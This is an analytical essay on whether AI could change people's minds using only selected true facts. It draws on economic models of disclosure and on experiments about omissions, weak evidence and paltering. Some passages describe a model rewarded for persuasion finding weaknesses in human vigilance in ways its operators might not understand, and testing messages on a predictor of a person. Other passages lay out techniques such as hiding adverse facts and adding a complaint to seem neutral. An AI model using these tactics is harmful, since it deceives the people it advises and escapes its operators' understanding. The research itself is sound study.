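The first premise follows partly from the nature of evidence, because on any uncertain question some of the facts point the wrong way. If 30 per cent of the facts favour the false answer, a stock of 1,000 contains about 300 such facts, more than anyone would listen to in a conversation. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that language models are trained on a much wider range of facts and opinions than any one person has encountered, and that little-known facts can be useful in argument.

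The amount of support for a conclusion varies by question, and we need evidence to know how much a particular conclusion has. A persuader could talk for days about whether a minimum wage helps the poor without repeating a fact or telling a lie. Someone arguing that Paris is not in France could mention Paris, Texas, but would soon run out of supporting facts.

People's beliefs must depend to some extent on what they hear, because someone who reached the same opinion whatever they heard would not be learning from evidence. The size of the effect is an empirical question. The order of the facts would not affect a perfect reasoner, who would reach the same view of a job from the same twenty facts whichever came first, but how much it affects people is also an empirical question. A listener who suspects that someone has picked the facts can allow for it, and theorists have worked out limits on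 how far selection can move a listener who reasons correctly.

The premise about vigilance is more surprising, because it uses Mercier's own account against his conclusion. For vigilance to protect listeners, they must respond consistently to cues such as how well a claim fits what they know and what the speaker stands to gain, since accepting and rejecting claims at random would protect nobody. A system that observed enough conversations could learn to predict those responses.

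Jones and Bergen describe how this might happen through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for outputs that achieve a chosen result. Researchers have used it to train systems that play the board game Go better than the researchers can. Jones and Bergen suggest that a model rewarded for changing minds might likewise find weaknesses in people's epistemic vigilance, and that its operators might not understand why its arguments worked. No one would have to write down a theory of vigilance first.

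A process can be regular and still be very hard to model. The listener's reaction to a seventy-minute commute may depend on a remark their father once made about trains, which no database contains. An AI could ask questions to fill some of the gaps, as Jones and Bergen point out. But people don't always know what influences them, and a listener may grow wary of an adviser who asks too many questions.

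#### How much testing on a model could gain

Even with just the twenty facts about the job, a persuader could choose and order five of them in 1,860,480 ways. If each fact has three accurate wordings, there are over 450 million possible messages. No human adviser could consider more than a few, and none could try two on the same listener and compare the results, because the first message would already have changed the listener.

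Kokotajlo imagines messages tailored so well to their target that they could make it adopt a belief or switch sides, and suggests that these would work better against AIs than against humans. An attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something works, but nobody can copy a person. An accurate enough predictor of a person would be the closest thing to a copy, so an attacker could experiment on that instead. Rough versions of such predictors already exist. Jones and Bergen describe using language models as digital focus groups for testing messages, and cite research in which models' judgements of persuasiveness agreed fairly well with people's.

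The benefit of this testing depends on how much messages differ in their effect and how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose the true messages an adviser could send would move a listener by 5 percentage points on average, and their effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows the shift the adviser can expect from sending the message with the highest forecast. In the last column, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the real effects.

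| Messages tested on the model | Expected shift with perfect forecasts (pp) | Expected shift with imperfect forecasts (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 15 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 15 |

The first hundred tests triple the effect if the forecasts are perfect, but the next 999,900 add only about 9 points. Imperfect forecasts halve the gain from testing, because the message with the highest forecast is often one whose effect the system has overestimated. These numbers are invented, and real effects may not follow a bell curve. If one fact in a million concerns something that matters enormously to this listener, a long search could increase the effect far more than the table shows. If the 450 million messages are mostly the same few points in a different order, it would increase the effect less. So the fourth premise is safe as a claim about what an AI with a good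 model could do, but how much it matters in practice depends on facts about people.

#### What surviving a fact-check achieves

The premise about fact-checking is nearly true by definition if checking means rating claims one at a time. Each claim that checks out also makes the listener more willing to believe the next one.

A fact-checker could instead ask what the message leaves out, but it is harder to say which omissions count as faults. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which uses open argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They suggest that there may be no clear line between the two, and give selective use of facts as their example. Every advocate leaves something out, so a rule against omission would forbid most argument.

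Surviving a check also helps the persuader only by keeping a fact from losing its force later. It can't make a fact persuasive if it didn't impress the listener in the first place.

### Prediction without control

Even if all five premises are true, the strong claim could be false. Together they imply that an AI could find the most effective true message for a given listener, but even that message might not persuade the listener. The strong claim also requires a sixth premise, that for nearly every listener and nearly every conclusion, at least one true message would convince the listener of it.

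Let *M* be the set of true messages that a listener would sit through, and let *b*(*m*) be the listener's belief, from 0 to 100, after hearing message *m*. The ceiling is the highest value of *b*(*m*) in *M*. A persuader with poor forecasts picks a message that leaves belief below the ceiling. Better forecasts bring the persuader closer to the ceiling, and perfect forecasts allow the persuader to reach it, but no forecast can raise it. If the ceiling is 45, a perfect predictor will know that every message in *M* leaves the listener more doubtful than convinced.

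A pocket calculator is an extreme example of something that can be predicted but not persuaded. Anyone who knows arithmetic can predict its answers perfectly, but nobody can get it to answer 54 to 7 × 8. The person who promised a sick parent not to change jobs may be just as hard to sway on that question but easy to sway on another. A persuader who foresaw the refusal would do better to try somebody else.

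Defenders of the strong claim can reply that *M* is larger than it looks because a conversation contains many messages, and what the listener hears in March may change how they respond in June. This is why Amodei writes of months and years. A persuader with a year has at least as many options as one with half an hour, so if the listener is willing to keep talking and events are otherwise the same, the ceiling over a year can't be lower and might be much higher. This makes the sixth premise more plausible for long relationships, but time alone doesn't establish it, since people who spend years with someone who argues for a religion or a party often keep their own views.

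The weak claim doesn't need the sixth premise. Suppose ten million people vote and one candidate leads by 5.05 million to 4.95 million. If a persuader switches one in a hundred of the leader's supporters and fails with the rest, the other candidate wins by 1,000 votes. The best guess from Kalla and Broockman's studies of late campaign contact is that it switches one voter in 800. At that rate, reaching all 5.05 million supporters would switch only about 6,300. The persuader would have to be roughly eight times as effective, which is a big improvement but far short of controlling anyone's mind.

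Prediction is also more useful for the weak claim, because the persuader can choose whom to approach. A system that correctly identified the 2 per cent of supporters who were easiest to move would need to persuade only half of them.

### What would count against each claim

Altman told Cowen that somebody once warned him never to think he was immune to propaganda, because "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." This may be wise advice, but no failed attempt at persuasion could refute it. Someone who believes the strong claim can likewise explain any listener's resistance by saying that the predictor wasn't good enough.

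A fairer test would track how persuasion changes as prediction improves. Researchers could check a system's forecasts of how people react to messages it had not seen, then measure how far its best messages moved them. If the forecasts became steadily more accurate while many listeners still stopped well short of the conclusion, that would be good evidence against the strong claim. The evidence would be stronger if the system correctly forecast that none of the messages would work. Either result would apply only to the messages and length of contact tested.

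Average effects are weak evidence for or against the strong claim. A system that moves a million people by one point each may be unable to get any given person among them to take a particular step. Evidence for the strong claim would have to show that most of the people approached reached conclusions someone had picked beforehand, including conclusions they firmly rejected at the start.

The weak claim is easier to test because it concerns real outcomes. Large randomised trials in which well-informed AI persuaders failed to change votes, purchases or other decisions would count against it, as would evidence that the effects wear off before people have to decide. Jones and Bergen mention that the claim could also fail if AI doesn't improve on the most persuasive messages humans can already write, or if both sides use AI and their efforts cancel out. An experiment with a single persuader can't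 detect cancelling, so a fair test would let listeners hear from rivals with equally good systems.

Society may also adapt because, unlike a flawed computer program, people notice that something odd is going on, warn each other and become harder to fool. Kokotajlo accepts that people have grown wise to earlier forms of propaganda, but he points out that a system learning from a whole population's reactions would get feedback much faster than the old propagandists did, perhaps too fast for the public to catch up. He also mentions suggestions that printing helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. If those suggestions are right, societies can adapt eventually but suffer enormous damage first, which is enough to support the weak claim.

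People may find it particularly hard to adapt to truthful selection, because there is no false story to warn each other about. They would have to learn to ask what was missing and have a way to find out. An independent AI could help by listing the facts the first AI left out. Amodei thinks defences against AI propaganda will only be possible with comparably powerful AI, and warns that people without such AI would find it very difficult to overthrow a repressive government that had it. On this view, the outcome depends less on how vigilant people are than on whether they can consult a second adviser with different interests.

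## How far selected truths can move a listener in theory

How far a one-sided set of true facts moves a listener depends largely on what the listener assumes about the facts the adviser left out. In the job offer example, suppose the listener starts at even odds (50 per cent) that accepting is right, and that each favourable fact doubles the odds while each adverse fact halves them. A listener who hears all twenty facts, ten of each kind, stays at 50 per cent because the doublings and halvings cancel out.

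If the adviser mentions only the ten favourable facts and the listener takes them at face value, the odds double ten times and reach 1,024 to 1. The listener is then 99.9 per cent sure, although the adviser has said nothing false. Real facts would usually move the listener less, because they overlap. Someone who has heard that the firm pays for training learns less from hearing that it promotes its own staff.

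If the listener knows that there are twenty facts and that the adviser always mentions every favourable one, they can infer that the ten missing facts are all adverse. They can then halve the odds ten times and return to 50 per cent, even if they never hear about the commute or the evening work.

A suspicious listener can also overcorrect. The adviser in the earlier example mentioned nine good points and three bad ones, which at face value gives odds of 64 to 1. A listener who assumes the worst about the other eight facts counts nine good and eleven bad, and lowers their estimate to 20 per cent. The adviser could raise it to 50 per cent by mentioning the tenth good point. Admitting the remaining bad points would not lower the estimate, because the listener has already assumed them.

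### When the listener can't count the missing facts

Listeners rarely know how many facts an adviser had to choose from. What they should believe depends on how often facts are favourable. Suppose two-thirds of the facts about a job favour it if it is right for the listener, and one-third do if it is wrong. A favourable fact then doubles the odds that the job is right, as before.

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the adviser had only ten facts and a 10 per cent chance that there were twenty. The adviser mentions all the favourable facts, of which there are ten. The listener should now be 79 per cent confident that the job is good, rather than 99.9 per cent. Even a good job would rarely have ten favourable facts out of ten, but ten out of twenty is unremarkable, so hearing ten should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that there were twenty from 10 to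 41 per cent.

The adviser may also have more favourable facts than there is time to mention. In the table, the listener knows how many facts were available and hears ten favourable ones. In the middle column, these are all the favourable facts, while in the last column the adviser had time for only ten and may have had more.

| Facts available | Belief if there are no other favourable facts (%) | Belief if there may be others (%) |
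|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 91 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 64 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 50 |

A larger stock of facts lowers belief in both columns. If the adviser has mentioned every favourable fact, a larger stock means more adverse ones. If the adviser ran out of time, ten favourable facts are easier to find in a larger stock, whether or not the job is good. With 100 facts to choose from, the adviser could almost certainly find ten favourable ones about a bad job, so hearing them should leave the listener at 50 per cent.

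An AI's large store of facts therefore puts it at a disadvantage with a wary listener, who knows it has more to select from. If the listener is considering a job, ten good points from a colleague who knows a dozen things about the firm should count for more than ten from an AI that has read everything about it. A large store can still help if it contains a fact that would be very unlikely to exist unless the job were good, because the listener can't dismiss that fact as the product of a long search.

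### How silence can force an adviser to reveal everything

If listeners treat silence as bad news, a persuader may have to disclose even unfavourable facts. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them, and who earns more commission the more the buyer orders. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing strategy, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. The economist Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument a year earlier.

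Suppose the commute is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 minutes, and the adviser knows which. If every adviser kept quiet, the listener would assume the average, 40 minutes, so advisers with a commute of 10, 20 or 30 minutes would do better to disclose it. Silence would then suggest one of the four longer commutes, which average 55 minutes, so advisers with 40 or 50 would disclose theirs too. The adviser with 60 would then rather disclose it than let the listener assume 65, the average of the two remaining commutes. Only the adviser with the 70-minute commute gains nothing by speaking, so the listener can infer from silence that the commute is 70 minutes. Economists call this process unravelling.

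Milgrom's proof is shorter. A salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A buyer who allows for the salesman's motives will also be right about quality on average. If the buyer's opinion is never too low and is right on average, it can never be too high.

The result depends on several assumptions:

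- The adviser can't lie, because the listener can check any report or the law punishes false ones.
- The listener knows what information the adviser has, and so can tell when something is missing.
- Disclosure costs nothing, and the listener can take in every fact.
- The listener knows what the adviser wants and which facts would help.
- The listener works out why the adviser might keep quiet, and the adviser expects this.

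Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in effect has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Unravelling stops if some advisers don't know the answer. Suppose the commute is equally likely to be short or long and 80 per cent of advisers know which. Those who know it is short say so, while those who know it is long stay silent, as do those who don't know. Out of 100 advisers, 60 are silent, and for 50 of these the commute is long. A listener who hears nothing should therefore put the chance of a long commute at 83 per cent. An adviser who knows the commute is long prefers this to disclosing it, which would make the listener certain.

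Limited attention also prevents full disclosure. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer therefore doesn't learn everything, despite knowing the salesman's strategy.

### Choosing the fact that suits the listener

A persuader who has time for only one fact has an advantage if they can predict the listener's tastes. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) gives the example of ski resorts that use Facebook data to show family activities to parents and parties to younger skiers. In the paper's model, an offer has two features and the sender can describe only one.

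Suppose the job's two features are its training and its manager. The listener is equally likely to value each at anything from 0 to 1, and accepts the job if the expected total is above 1. An adviser who knows nothing about the listener's tastes describes one feature at random. The listener assumes the other is worth 0.5, so accepts half the time.

An adviser who can predict the listener's tastes describes the feature that this listener will value more. An unwary listener still assumes the other feature is worth 0.5, and now accepts 75 per cent of the time. A wary listener realises the other feature must be worth less than the one described. If the adviser describes the manager, and the listener values the manager at 0.6, the training is worth between 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 on average. The wary listener accepts 56 per cent of the time, so wariness removes most of the adviser's gain from prediction.

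Predicting the listener's tastes can even make the adviser less persuasive. If the listener needs an expected total of only 0.6, describing a feature at random succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Describing the better feature succeeds with only 84 per cent of wary listeners, because those who hear about a mediocre feature infer that the other is worse. The adviser might therefore want to promise not to study the listener's tastes, but the promise isn't credible, because breaking it would raise the success rate to 99 per cent with a listener who believed it.

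Hoffmann and colleagues also find that, for many common distributions of tastes, wary listeners make better decisions when the sender picks the best feature to disclose than when the feature is chosen at random. They learn about the feature they care about most and can infer something about the other. This kind of steering is honest, and it depends on listeners knowing that the sender chose which feature to disclose.

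### Choosing what to find out

A persuader can also influence a listener by deciding which evidence will exist. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without evidence and convict 30 per cent with perfect evidence.

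The prosecutor must report the full outcome of any investigation, but decides whom to question and which tests to run. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation that wins him the most convictions implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed it to win convictions, but half of the defendants it implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty.

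The judge's belief in guilt is 50 per cent for the 60 implicated defendants and zero for the other 40. The average is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 per cent, the same as the judge's starting belief. The average must match the starting belief for anyone who updates correctly and knows how the evidence arises, because someone who expected the evidence to make them more confident on average should be more confident already.

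The rule limits how often a persuader can get a listener to act. If the listener starts with belief *p* and acts only when belief reaches *t*, the limit is *p*/*t* of occasions. For the judge, who starts at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5, this is 60 per cent. If the judge required 90 per cent confidence, he would convict at most a third of defendants.

The example also shows why average belief can be a poor guide to behaviour. The prosecutor raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60 per cent without changing the judge's average belief in guilt. The rule constrains only the average across all defendants, so beliefs about a particular group can shift. Among guilty defendants, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 30 to 50 per cent.

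#### Why the prosecutor has to be bound by a rule

The evidence persuades the judge because the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ran and trusts the reported outcome. If the prosecutor could claim anything, he would call every defendant guilty and the judge would ignore him. Theorists use the term "commitment" for the ability to bind oneself to a disclosure rule.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor need not commit to reporting every outcome. The results are the same if he can hide an outcome but not falsify it, as long as the judge knows which investigation he chose. The judge will then treat silence as a sign of innocence. In Kamenica's (2019) restatement, full commitment is equivalent to publicly choosing what to learn and then deciding which verifiable facts to reveal.

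Selective reporting is more dangerous when the listener doesn't know about it. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs the investigation three times, with independent results for innocent defendants, and reports any result that points to guilt. This implicates 57 of the 70 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones. A judge who thinks there was only one investigation convicts all 87. If the judge knows what happened, nobody is convicted, because only about a third of those implicated are guilty.

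Some institutions make it harder to select evidence in secret. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite the American rule that prosecutors must disclose important evidence favourable to the accused, and medical journals' requirement that researchers register trials before enrolling patients. Private conversations with an AI adviser have no such rule by default. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that persuaders without commitment can never gain more than those with it, but the proof covers only listeners who reason correctly about the persuader's behaviour.

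The prosecutor also has to know the judge's starting belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all ran the best possible investigation, that rate implies that 20 per cent of defendants are guilty. If the new prosecutor designed the investigation as if 30 per cent were guilty, only 37 per cent of those it implicated would be guilty, and the judge would acquit them all. Accurately predicting what a listener already believes could therefore help a persuader greatly, even against a perfect reasoner.

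### Reinterpreting what the listener already knows

A persuader can sometimes change a listener's mind without adding or hiding any facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer a new interpretation of facts that the listener already has. Their listener accepts it only if it makes those facts at least as probable as the listener's own interpretation does. This resembles plausibility checking, and it limits what the persuader can achieve:

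new belief in a conclusion ≤ prior belief in it ÷ probability of the known facts under the listener's own interpretation

In their example, a broker wants an investor called Pat to buy a fund that had high returns last year. Pat thinks that 20 per cent of such funds are good, and that 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad ones have high returns in a given year. The probability of high returns is therefore 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35 per cent. Given last year's returns, Pat puts the probability that the fund is good at 0.15/0.35, or 43 per cent, but will invest only if it is at least 50 per cent.

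The broker could claim that good funds always have high returns and bad ones never do. That would make Pat certain, but it implies that only 20 per cent of funds have high returns. Pat's own view explains last year better, so Pat rejects the claim. The broker does best by saying that good funds always have high returns and that 18.75 per cent of bad ones do too. This implies that 35 per cent of all funds have high returns, which matches Pat's own view. Pat's belief that the fund is good then rises to 0.20/0.35, or 57 per cent, which is the highest any interpretation can achieve and enough to make Pat invest. If Pat had thought that only 10 per cent of funds were good, the broker could have raised that belief to at most 33 per cent, and Pat would not have invested.

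The limit matters only when the listener finds the conclusion less likely than the facts. Someone who is 50 per cent sure of a conclusion about a job has no protection if the known facts had less than a 50 per cent chance of turning out as they did, which is true of almost any long, detailed record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that, with enough ambiguous information, a persuader can induce any belief that the unambiguous facts don't rule out, provided the listener is willing to consider any interpretation. But enough unambiguous information can block any false conclusion.

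Hearing the correct interpretation may not help a listener much. In another of their examples, an entrepreneur has failed twice and then succeeded three times. An investor who correctly thinks that the chance of success never changed puts the next venture's chance at 57 per cent. A persuader raises this to 80 per cent by saying that "this time is different" and only the last three ventures count. The persuader's account fits the record better because the persuader chose it after seeing the record. The record has a probability of 8.3 per cent under that account and 1.7 per cent under the true one. A truth constraint might not stop such a persuader, since nobody can easily check whether an entrepreneur has changed.

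Listeners in this theory don't invent interpretations of their own, and in the basic version they don't trust an interpretation any less when it comes from someone with a stake in persuading them. In *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023), listeners are stricter and reject any interpretation that gets the overall frequency of different kinds of news wrong. Persuaders can still gain if they are free to change the interpretation to suit the news.

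Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that persuaders do better with private, tailored messages, because listeners differ in their starting beliefs and in how they already explain the facts. A predictor with information about both could calculate the ceiling on how far each person can be moved and look for an interpretation that reaches it. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats computation as a major part of what makes persuasive messages hard to produce, so cheaper computing could bring persuaders closer to these ceilings.

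### What rival persuaders change

A rival can help a listener by supplying the missing facts, but a second recruiter from the same firm would not help. If a rival who wants the listener to stay in the old job mentions all ten adverse facts, even a listener who takes everything at face value ends at 50 per cent. If the rival knows only five of them, the odds are still 32 to 1 in favour of accepting.

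Competition also helps unwary listeners in Hoffmann and colleagues' model. If two similar employers each describe their best feature, an unwary listener overrates both jobs but still picks the same job a wary listener would.

When persuaders compete over interpretations, they can lead a listener to ignore real evidence. Suppose a rival tells Pat that every fund, good or bad, was bound to have high returns last year. This explains the returns perfectly, so Pat adopts it and goes back to 20 per cent. The broker can't win Pat back, because an interpretation that raises Pat's belief from 20 to 50 per cent can give last year's returns a probability of at most 40 per cent, while the rival's gives them 100 per cent. If Pat's original view was right, the correct belief was 43 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that competition may be why beliefs seem so stubborn in public life, even though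 individual persuaders, such as the Miami canvassers, can move people a long way.

### Whether listeners discount enough

Theory can't establish whether real listeners allow for the adviser's selection of points. The adviser's ten good points have no effect on listeners who fully allow for it, but make listeners who ignore it almost certain.

Partial discounting may not help much. Suppose the listener knows there are ten other facts but guesses that three are good and seven are bad. That makes thirteen good facts and seven bad ones in total, which gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98 per cent. Even a listener who guesses that nine of the ten are bad ends at 80 per cent. Experiments therefore need to measure how much people discount, as well as whether they do.

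Researchers can test whether listeners discount one-sided advice enough by taking many questions on which the evidence is evenly balanced and randomly assigning each listener an adviser who argues for or against. Listeners who discounted correctly would, on average, end where they began, whichever side they heard. If advisers consistently moved listeners towards the side they argued, that would suggest that people discount too little. Researchers can also vary the rules that bind the persuader. Frechette (2017) did this in a laboratory game by changing how often senders had to keep to a disclosure rule they had announced.

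## Whether people allow for what is left out

People check whether the claims they hear are plausible, so a listener who is never told about the seventy-minute commute has nothing to object to. They will notice the omission only if they wonder what else the adviser could have said.

Ordinary conversation gives people little reason to wonder what has been left out. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, a paper on how children decide whom to trust, points out that, according to several theories of language, listeners routinely assume a speaker has told them enough. If a colleague says that two people are coming to lunch, you don't ask whether there is a third. A persuader who chooses which truths to tell relies on the same assumption.

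### What children notice

Children can nevertheless spot an omission when they know what is missing. In *Sins of Omission*, Gweon and colleagues (2014) had six- and seven-year-olds watch a puppet teach someone about a toy. The puppet always demonstrated one function, which was either the toy's only function or one of four. The children rated the puppet lower when it had left functions out, although the demonstration was the same. In a second experiment, six-year-olds explored a toy more broadly if their teacher had left something out before, evidently because they had concluded that this teacher's demonstrations were incomplete.

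Younger children need more help to notice omissions. In a follow-up by Gweon and Asaba, *Order Matters* (2018), 28 six- and seven-year-olds could tell a teacher who demonstrated everything from one who left something out, regardless of which they saw first. The 82 four- and five-year-olds could do so only if they saw the complete demonstration first, apparently because it gave them a standard for judging the incomplete one.

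The teacher in these experiments had nothing to gain by hiding the other functions, and the children could compare the lesson with the toy. Someone taking advice about a job is usually in a worse position, because the adviser is their main source of information about what the job involves.

### When a weak argument backfires

A listener can sometimes infer that missing facts are unfavourable without knowing what they are. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, who gives circumstantial evidence, a juror may become more inclined to acquit, reasoning that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

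In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested this explanation with an online game that 723 people completed. Each participant acted as a judge and decided whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, were on average longer or shorter than five inches. Two contestants could see all the sticks, and each could show the judge one stick. The judge knew that one contestant would win a reward for a verdict of "longer" and the other for "shorter".

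Before judging, participants looked at an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. About two-thirds (485 people) expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When a contestant then showed these people a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, such as a six-inch stick to argue for "longer", they leaned against that contestant's case. Their belief in it averaged 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant undecided. The other 238 participants, who had not expected the strongest stick, averaged 50.1 after seeing the same weak evidence.

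The game also allows a rough check on whether the wary judges were wary enough. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine, and the contestant arguing for "longer" always shows the longest. If that stick is six inches, none of the five is longer, and the chance that they average more than five inches is about 3 per cent. The wary judges lowered their estimate of that chance from 50 per cent to 34.7, about a third of the way to 3. Some of them may have thought that contestants only usually show their best stick, which would justify a smaller drop. Still, this looks like the partial discounting that can, in theory, leave a listener badly misled.

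There are other reasons for caution about the result. People's own answers determined which group they were in, so those who expected weaker sticks may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were thinking. Barnett and colleagues used strict attention checks, though, and the explanations people wrote suggest that many had thoughtful reasons for their answers. Everyone had also just imagined being a contestant, which makes a contestant's motives easier to see. A simpler theory predicts that weak evidence will backfire without any reasoning about motives. On this theory, people hold arguments to a minimum standard and treat anything below it as evidence against the claim. That doesn't explain why only the people who expected the strongest stick showed the effect, although the researchers' own model fitted the judgements only slightly better overall.

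Whether a listener draws the inference should also depend on what the speaker knows. Barnett and colleagues cite related work on faint praise, where "James has very good handwriting" sounds damning from someone who knows James's work well but is a compliment from someone who has seen only his handwriting.

### Reasoning about how someone chose their examples

Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, point out that a sender who wants to mislead without lying has to reveal something true, which gives the receiver something to reason from. They analyse this with a model in which people also infer how helpful the sender is.

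In an invented case, an adviser names three former employees of a firm, all of whom enjoyed the job. The listener thinks the firm is equally likely to be a good employer, where 80 per cent of former staff were content, or a poor one, where 30 per cent were. If the adviser picked the names at random, the listener should now be 95 per cent sure that the firm is good. If the adviser looked for happy people, the names are not evidence either way, since even a poor firm will have three. A listener who considers random and hand-picked names equally likely should end up 60 per cent sure that the firm is good. That listener should also lower the probability that the names were random from 50 to 21 per cent, because three happy people out of three is what a biased adviser would produce.

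Now suppose that one of the three had disliked the job. If the listener assumes that a biased adviser would never include such a person, the listener should conclude that the names were chosen at random and be 67 per cent sure that the firm is good. The adviser is therefore more persuasive than if all three had liked the job.

A persuader who understood this would include a complaint on purpose. When listeners are unsure whether a speaker has an agenda, the speaker may avoid the strongest arguments to seem neutral, a possibility that Barnett and colleagues call the "strong evidence effect". Some of their participants may have reasoned this way when they predicted that contestants would hold back their best stick. So persuaders can exploit a listener's alertness to one-sidedness, at least until the listener learns to suspect balanced messages too.

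### Trusting silence too much

People do worse when the speaker says nothing. In theory, a sender who can't lie should disclose nearly everything, because receivers will take silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld.

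Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers about their beliefs. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, so they weren't drawing the right conclusion from silence and then failing to act on it. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and these predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld. Predicting that silence would often go unpunished therefore took only ordinary human ability.

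The earlier example of a commute between 10 and 70 minutes shows how feedback could correct the mistake. Suppose listeners take silence to mean 55 minutes. Advisers whose jobs have 60- or 70-minute commutes will then keep quiet, so the average commute when an adviser is silent is actually 65 minutes. If listeners find out the actual commute each time, they will gradually raise their estimate to 65. An adviser whose job has a 60-minute commute then does better to disclose it, and over the next few rounds listeners can learn that silence means 70.

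Learning to allow for what is left out takes many rounds, with the truth revealed soon after each one. Someone choosing a job learns about the commute only after signing the contract, and may not choose again for years. People never get feedback on much of what an adviser leaves out, such as how a rejected job would have turned out.

### Sellers who asked the right question

A listener who asks a question can notice when it goes unanswered, but paltering can hide the omission behind a true but misleading answer. Rogers and colleagues staged a negotiation in which 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The sellers knew the land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. They also knew the buyer's firm built housing, and the researchers prompted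 them to ask whether this buyer planned commercial development.

None of the buyers planned to build housing. Some admitted this, and others lied and said they did. The rest paltered, giving true but misleading replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The table shows what the sellers believed afterwards, the lowest price they would accept, and their ratings of the buyer on scales from 1 to 7.

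| Measure | Truth | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who thought the buyer planned commercial use (%) | 92 | 8 | 3 |
| Lowest acceptable price ($ million) | 53.6 | 46.5 | 45.2 |
| Trust in the buyer, before learning the truth | 4.67 | 5.05 | 4.82 |
| Buyer's honesty, after learning the truth | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and the differences in belief and price were small enough to be due to chance. Sellers trusted buyers who paltered no less than buyers who told the truth. The palter had not answered the sellers' question, though a buyer who really planned housing could have simply said "no". By the logic of unravelling, sellers should have inferred the real plan from the evasion, but almost none did.

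The setting did favour the buyers. The buyers had trained to deliver their reply convincingly, and it fitted what sellers already knew about the firm, so it easily passed the plausibility check. The stakes were also low. Sellers earned a bonus that rose with the sale price, but the difference between the minimum prices they set after a palter and after the truth was worth only about $1.80 in bonus per seller. Mercier would expect more vigilance from someone selling real land.

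Paltering seems to be common where the stakes are higher. In a survey by Rogers and colleagues of 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, 52 per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21 per cent said they lied outright that often. One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other work, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the paper's data, has statements from her four co-authors. Three say that she helped collect data only for this survey, and not for the negotiation experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

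#### After the palter comes to light

Once the sellers learned what the buyer had planned, they judged palterers nearly as harshly as liars. Their trust in buyers who had paltered fell by 1.85 points, compared with 2.24 for buyers who had lied, and their willingness to negotiate again fell by about 2.1 points in both cases. In a separate online study of 155 people, participants who imagined discovering a palter rated it about as unethical as a lie.

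This qualifies a truthful adviser's advantage over a liar, because telling the truth is safer than lying only if the listener doesn't later feel misled. But listeners discover a palter only if somebody gives them the missing fact, as the researchers did here by handing the sellers an envelope.

Punishment deters people only if they expect it, and palterers seem not to expect it. Rogers and colleagues ran another version of the negotiation by online chat, with real participants on both sides, and analyzed 98 pairs. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8.

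In this version, buyers instructed to palter earned about the same overall as buyers instructed to be honest, counting negotiations that ended without a deal. They made 16 per cent more profit when they struck a deal, but 15 per cent of their negotiations failed, against 2 per cent for the other group. The sellers may not have seen through the deception, since 83 per cent of those facing buyers instructed to palter believed that the buyer planned housing. This wrong idea of what the land was worth to the buyer may have made it harder to agree on a price.

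### Why wariness works in some settings and fails in others

Knowing what the speaker wants helps people allow for what is left out, but it isn't enough. The judges in the stick game knew exactly what each contestant wanted, and two-thirds of them expected contestants to choose their evidence accordingly. The sellers knew that a buyer wants a low price, but almost all of those who heard a true but misleading statement were deceived.

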